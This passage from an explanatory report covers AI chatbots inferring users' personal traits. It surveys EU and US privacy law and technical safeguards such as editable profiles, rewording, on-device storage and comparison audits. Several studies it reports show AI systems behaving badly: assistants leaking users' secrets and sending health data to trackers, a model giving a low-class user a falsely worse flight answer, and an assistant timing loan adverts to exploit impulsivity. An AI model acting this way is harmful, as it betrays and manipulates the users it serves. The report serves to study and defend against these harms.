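The rules on political adverts are the strictest. An advertiser may use personal data to target online political adverts only if the data came from the person herself and she explicitly agreed to this use. It may not profile her with Article 9 data. Cambridge Analytica's method would break the first condition, since most of its data came from the friends of people who had taken a quiz. But personality isn't an Article 9 trait, so a campaign could still target introverts who had agreed to this use of their data. Meta and Google avoided these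 rules by ceasing to run political adverts in the EU.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to many of the EU's digital laws. The part on AI is already law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026. The new law keeps the bans on manipulation and exploitation and, from 2 December 2026, also bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. It postpones the rules for high-risk systems, such as many used in hiring and lending, to December 2027.

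The part of the Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal, so the GDPR's existing text still applies. The governments of the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations on the final text can start only once the European Parliament has a position too, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In *Ranking*, noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counted over 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament on the GDPR and a related privacy law.

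The most disputed change was to the definition of personal data. The Commission proposed that information should not count as personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. It said this followed the Court's case law, but the EU's data protection authorities objected that it went further. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White).

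The member states rejected the new definition. They prefer to have the authorities set out when pseudonymisation prevents people other than the original company from identifying someone. Under the Commission's wording, a middleman who sells coded profiles but can't identify anybody from them might escape the GDPR, even if the buyer can.

A leaked early draft would also have limited Article 9 to data that reveal a sensitive trait directly. This would have reversed the Lithuanian ruling and removed most inferences from the article's protection, but the Commission dropped the idea before it published the proposal. The member states' position makes it easier to use sensitive data to train AI, with added safeguards. According to noyb, this creates "massive loopholes for AI".

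### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. About twenty states have passed their own, and most of these let people opt out of profiling used for decisions on matters such as credit, housing or jobs. An opt-out protects fewer people than a consent requirement because most people leave default settings alone.

California's Consumer Privacy Act treats inferences as personal information if a company draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, psychology, behaviour or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who request their data are entitled to see the inferences a company has made internally, though not the formula behind them. California's law is clearer about inferences than the GDPR, whose definition of personal data doesn't mention them.

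California's protection for sensitive information is weaker. People can tell a company to limit its use of such information, but only if the company collects or uses it to infer characteristics about them. In the Meta case, by contrast, the CJEU held that the company's aim made no difference. California's approach avoids treating every shopping list as sensitive, but it gives companies a reason not to examine closely what their systems have learned.

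In September 2025 California approved rules on automated systems used for decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Companies that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A company must tell people before it uses a system on them, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how the system reached its result. It can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

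The Californian rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A lender can avoid them by having an employee who understands the score, considers other information and has the authority to overrule it. Under *SCHUFA*, the score itself could still count as an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The Californian rules also exclude advertising, which an earlier draft had covered. If the user in Lyon lived in Los Angeles, the rules would help her challenge the refused loan but not an advert for one.

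Some other states go further on particular points. Minnesota lets people question the result of profiling and learn why they got it. If the decision was based on inaccurate data, they can have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered. This resembles the right to challenge that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed, but Minnesota's law covers inaccurate data rather than unreasonable conclusions. Washington's health privacy law explicitly covers health information that a company infers from other data, such as shopping records.

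Colorado generally requires consent for sensitive inferences, except for some temporary ones. For the exception to apply, the purpose must be obvious to a reasonable person, and the company must delete the inference within 24 hours and not share it or use it for anything else. Under these conditions, a chatbot could infer from someone's questions that she is pregnant and warn her about a painkiller without asking for consent.

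## Which safeguards reduce which risk

Legal rights of access and objection do little for someone who can't tell that a company has violated them. Technical safeguards can protect people without a complaint or lawsuit, but none eliminates all four risks.

| Safeguard | Singling out | Inferring traits | Manipulation | Discrimination | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A profile the user can edit | A little | Removes wrong or unwanted entries | A little | A little | Her time |
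| Keeping less data | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | The system forgets useful things |
| Disguising text | Partly | Partly | Hardly | Hardly | Her own style |
| Storage on her device | Against outsiders | Against outsiders | No | Only if nobody can demand the file | Weaker models |
| Comparison audits | No | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Many accounts or volunteers |

### Profiles that users can see and edit

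Deleting a saved note doesn't change what a chatbot infers about a user during a conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a dashboard that showed a user the model's current guesses about her age, gender, education and social class as she typed, along with its confidence in each. They trained simple classifiers to read these traits from the activations of the open model Llama 2, using conversations in which language models played users with known traits. A user could also set a trait herself, and the program then shifted the activations to match and produced a new answer.

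Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used the dashboard to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six messages, the guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over the whole conversation, the guesses were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed him why. One woman got better answers after she set her gender to male, and said this made her sad.

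Eleven participants enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it again, although five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot assumed. Correcting those assumptions could also be unpleasant because, as one participant pointed out, a poor user would have to mark herself as poor.

Monteiro and colleagues studied what people want to do with inferences about themselves once they see them. Their tool read the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, inferred things they hadn't stated, and linked each inference to the messages behind it. ChatGPT itself may not have made the same inferences. Participants rated their comfort with 215 of the inferences at an average of 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

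Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the chatbot company, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Participants also wanted different controls, and a single on/off switch can't provide them all. One wanted to tell the chatbot that it had concluded too much from a single request ("I only asked you one time"). Others accepted an accurate inference but wanted it kept from third parties or wanted it to expire when the task ended. Users of AI companions in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) had similar wishes. One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, and another wanted to mark memories as outdated or wrong.

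Few users may bother with such controls, however. When Pew Research Center (2019) directed Facebook users to the page that listed their supposed traits and interests, 74% said they hadn't known that the list existed. Chatbot users also rarely decide what goes into their profiles, as *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) confirmed with 7,051 of ChatGPT's memory updates. Users can't directly delete some memories, which *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, calls "internal memory".

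Dash and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a tool that doesn't rely on users checking their profiles. It reads a message before the user sends it and predicts the note that ChatGPT might save. If the note would be sensitive, the tool warns the user and suggests a different wording. In one example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

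One safeguard is a tool that rewords a user's messages so that they reveal less about the user. Researchers tested it on about 36 messages that had led to saved notes. GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the new versions as revealing less, and the researchers judged that 87–91% kept their usefulness. The test didn't measure whether ChatGPT would save fewer notes. A system could still infer a cannabis habit from a reworded question about how to quit, because most people who ask that are probably asking for themselves. The tool also has to read everything a user types. It would probably have to run on another company's server, because its models had 20–32 billion parameters, too many for most phones.

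Even a user who reads her whole profile can't see how a company uses it. She may find the accurate entry "buys on impulse" without learning that the loan offer she got at 1 a.m. didn't go to other customers. The dashboard showed users a little more, because participants could change a trait and see how the AI's answer changed. Nearly half of them found biased answers this way.

### Collecting and keeping less

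A company can't leak or sell an entry it never stores. Many chatbots offer temporary chats, which neither use earlier memories nor add new ones (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026). This keeps a conversation out of the profile, but the company still receives it. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that ChatGPT kept temporary chats for up to 30 days and that a court had ordered OpenAI to preserve users' data because of a lawsuit by the New York Times.

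Deleting information is harder than not storing it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that the content of a deleted message can survive in the chatbot's replies. If a user deletes a message mentioning her pregnancy, the chatbot's advice about painkillers in pregnancy still reveals it.

Storing less data about each user works best against re-identification. In the earlier search among a million people, removing the rarest of the three features would leave 1,000 candidates instead of 10.

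Keeping less data works less well against inference, because the remaining entries may point to the same trait. In the earlier illness example, three of the four habits would still raise the probability of illness from 2% to 36%. Monteiro and colleagues therefore argue that users need control over the conclusions a system draws as well as the data it collects. Keeping less data also can't stop a chatbot from detecting a weakness within a single conversation, as the model trained on simulated users did.

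A company can also restrict where information goes. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, a flow of information respects a person's privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which she shared it. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her depression, but not her employer. An assistant that puts everything into one memory doesn't keep these settings separate.

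*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI assistants leak their users' secrets. A language model generated 48 fictional people with emails, chats, purchases and secrets. An assistant with access to all of a person's documents then answered messages on that person's behalf, while another model posed as an acquaintance and tried to extract a secret. On average, the five assistants tested revealed the secret to someone who shouldn't have known it in 15.8% of conversations.

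Adding an instruction to protect secrets cut the leak rate to 5.1%. It also reduced wrongful refusals to people who were allowed to know the secrets, from 36% to 28%. But one assistant, Kimi-K2, leaked more often under direct questioning with the instruction than without it. The instruction also didn't stop the search system from fetching documents containing the secret, which still happened about 62% of the time, so the assistant had to withhold information it should never have received.

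Keeping separate memories for work and personal life would prevent such disclosures earlier in the process. If a user's work memory doesn't include her chats with a friend about resigning, an assistant can't mention them in an email to her manager. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues recommend filtering out sensitive documents before the model sees them, though they didn't test separate memories. The drawback is that a work assistant with no record of a user's chemotherapy may book meetings during it.

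The narrowest option is a profile limited to one task. The website that logs people out after ten minutes could store "time limit: 20 minutes" instead of a general note that the user is slow. Anyone who knows the usual limit can still work out that she needed more time. But the entry doesn't suggest that she is slow at everything, which an employer might conclude from the general note.

It is uncertain how much less useful chatbots would be if they stored less about their users. One participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) worried that turning off memory would make the chatbot much worse at its task. In Google DeepMind's five-day trial, however, ratings of the chatbot rose about as fast without memory as with it, which suggests that such fears are often exaggerated, at least for advice about relationships.

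### Disguising the data

A user can also alter her text before anyone else reads it. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two ways of protecting public posts, one of which is to rewrite them. One language model finds the words that most reveal a trait, and another explains step by step how an attacker would infer the trait and then rewrites those passages.

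The second method leaves the text alone and adds a short string of characters to the end. A program randomly changes this string until a model given the post and asked about the writer's traits refuses to answer. The program needs the probabilities that the attacker's model assigns to its next words, so the researchers could use this method only on open models.

The table shows how often three models inferred traits correctly from one set of synthetic comments, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting.

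| Attacker's model | No defence | Rewriting | Rewriting and added string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (open) | 57% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 71% | 27% | Not available |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 68% | 24% | Not available |

The 0% overstates the protection, because an attacker who guessed at random whenever Llama refused would still be right about 13% of the time. An attacker could also delete the odd-looking string or switch to another model. Strings made for one model also weakened some others, but this was tested only on small open models.

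For a model that rarely refuses, one safeguard is to search for a string that makes it guess wrong, for example by labelling a woman as a man. This hides the user's real trait but could put a false entry in their profile.

Rewriting is harder to undo, but it protects some traits much better than others. With Llama 2 as the attacker, it cut correct guesses about location from 74% to 7%, but correct guesses about income only from 51% to 41%. Clues to income may be spread through a text, whereas a place name is easy to replace. The rewritten comments scored 87 out of 100 for keeping their meaning and staying readable. All the attackers were older models. In the test with three exam answers, Claude Fable 5 was far better than GPT-4o at matching writers to ages, so rewriting may offer less protection now. It also doesn't protect data that aren't text, such as what a user buys and when.

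Disguising someone's style has greater drawbacks. Arefin and Hammad's *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 reword tweets to suit 250 Twitter users, using each person's earlier tweets as a guide. Two other models compared each result with a human-written version and picked Claude's as the better fit for the person 49.7% of the time, so it was about as convincing as the human's.

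Claude then received neutral versions of the earlier tweets, without slang, personal details or cultural references. Its share fell to 13.0%, even though 94.8% of the neutral versions kept the original meaning.

This experiment measured the loss of personalisation but not the gain in privacy, because the researchers didn't test whether the neutral tweets made anyone harder to identify. About 48% of the neutral profiles still contained details of the person's private life, compared with 82% of the originals. The loss also matters only for uses such as ghostwriting, where the system has to sound like its user, and not for uses such as explaining tax rules.

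*Differential privacy* protects individuals in a large dataset by adding random noise to a calculation, so that any result is almost equally likely whether or not a particular person's data are included. It works well for calculating the norm. If a million users' preferred answer lengths are scored from 0 to 10, one person can change the average by at most 0.00001, so a little noise is enough to hide that person's score.

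Differential privacy adds noise so that one person's data barely affect the result, but a deviation profile is supposed to depend on one person's data. Noise strong enough to hide whose data the profile came from would also make it useless for personalisation. Weaker noise gives some privacy but makes the profile less accurate. If a company reversed a random quarter of the yes-or-no entries in a user's profile, she could plausibly deny any one of them, but a quarter of what the chatbot used would be wrong. Differential privacy can also protect the data that a model learns from, but as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out, this doesn't help when an assistant looks up a user's own emails.

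### Keeping the profile on the user's device

The norm and the profiles can be stored in different places. A company could calculate the norm with differential privacy and send it to every phone, and each phone could then calculate and store its owner's deviations. The company's employees couldn't read the profiles, and a thief who broke into its servers wouldn't find them.

Encrypted hardware, which Branwen wants for the guardian angel, offers similar protection on a server. A sealed-off part of the processor decrypts the data only while working on them and is designed to stop even the server's owner from reading them.

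Many existing products send users' data to a server instead of running a model locally. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues audited nine AI browser assistants and found that they typically did this. The assistants often sent the full content of a page, even on pages with health records, and in some cases included what the user had typed into a form. Some also shared users' prompts with outside trackers such as Google Analytics.

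Local storage has drawbacks. A phone can't run the largest models, and if it sends part of the profile to a stronger model on an ordinary server, that server then holds the information. A partner who knows the phone's passcode can also read the profile. Local storage doesn't protect a user from an employer or insurer that can demand the profile as a condition of a job or a policy.

Encryption also doesn't protect users from an assistant that serves an advertiser. Suppose a lender sends the same loan advert to every phone, with an instruction to display it when the owner is most likely to accept. One owner's profile shows that she buys on impulse at 1 a.m., so the assistant on her phone displays the advert then. The lender never sees her profile, but she gets the same offer at the same hour as if it had. If she accepts, the lender can also infer from the timing that she is probably impulsive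 at night. Preventing this would require changing the assistant's objective.

### Auditing by comparison

Someone who sees an advert on their phone at 1 a.m. cannot tell what other people saw. An auditor can find out by submitting the same request as users who are alike in all but one respect, then measuring how the answers, offers or prices differ.

Suppose an auditor sets up 1,000 accounts with a history of impulse buying and 1,000 without, and has them all ask a shop's chatbot the same question at 1 a.m. If 12% of the first group and 4% of the second get a loan offer, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, because 8 percentage points is more than six times the standard error, a measure of how much such gaps vary by chance. With only 20 accounts in each group, the same percentages would mean about two offers compared with one, which could easily be due to chance, and a user comparing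 her offers with a friend's would have even less evidence.

The auditor also has to compare identical accounts with each other, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question and some shops vary their prices at random, as Instacart said it did. A difference between accounts with different profiles is evidence that the profile matters only if it is larger than the differences between identical accounts.

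Invented accounts let an auditor change one feature at a time, but they can miss targeting that depends on a feature nobody thought to include. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes a method that uses real histories, in which people ask the same question from their own ChatGPT accounts. Because their profiles differ in many ways at once, it is harder to tell which profile entry caused a difference in the answers.

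An auditor with access to the model itself can change a trait it has inferred about the user without changing the conversation. Chen and colleagues did this with a question about travel to Hawaii. Llama 2's first answer included both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's inferred social class to low, the answer was that there were no direct flights. A user who saw only the second answer would have had little reason to doubt it.

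Comparisons can also reveal inferences that a company hasn't disclosed. Vekaria and colleagues found that several of the nine browser assistants inferred traits such as age, gender and income, and used them to personalise answers on other websites.

Matching users on the wrong feature can hide discrimination. In the earlier hiring example, the software rejected every applicant who was slow with the form, and disabled applicants were much more likely to be slow. An auditor who compared disabled applicants only with equally slow non-disabled applicants would find that the software rejected both groups and appeared to treat them alike. Comparing the groups without matching them for speed would reveal the gap in rejection rates, but not whether the job requires speed. The auditor would also need to know who is disabled, so volunteers would have to disclose a sensitive trait to help detect its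 misuse.

Matching is hardest for the most unusual people. Someone with a rare combination of traits may have no real match, so an auditor would have to copy her account, change one entry at a time and compare the results. Outside auditors can rarely do this without the company's cooperation.
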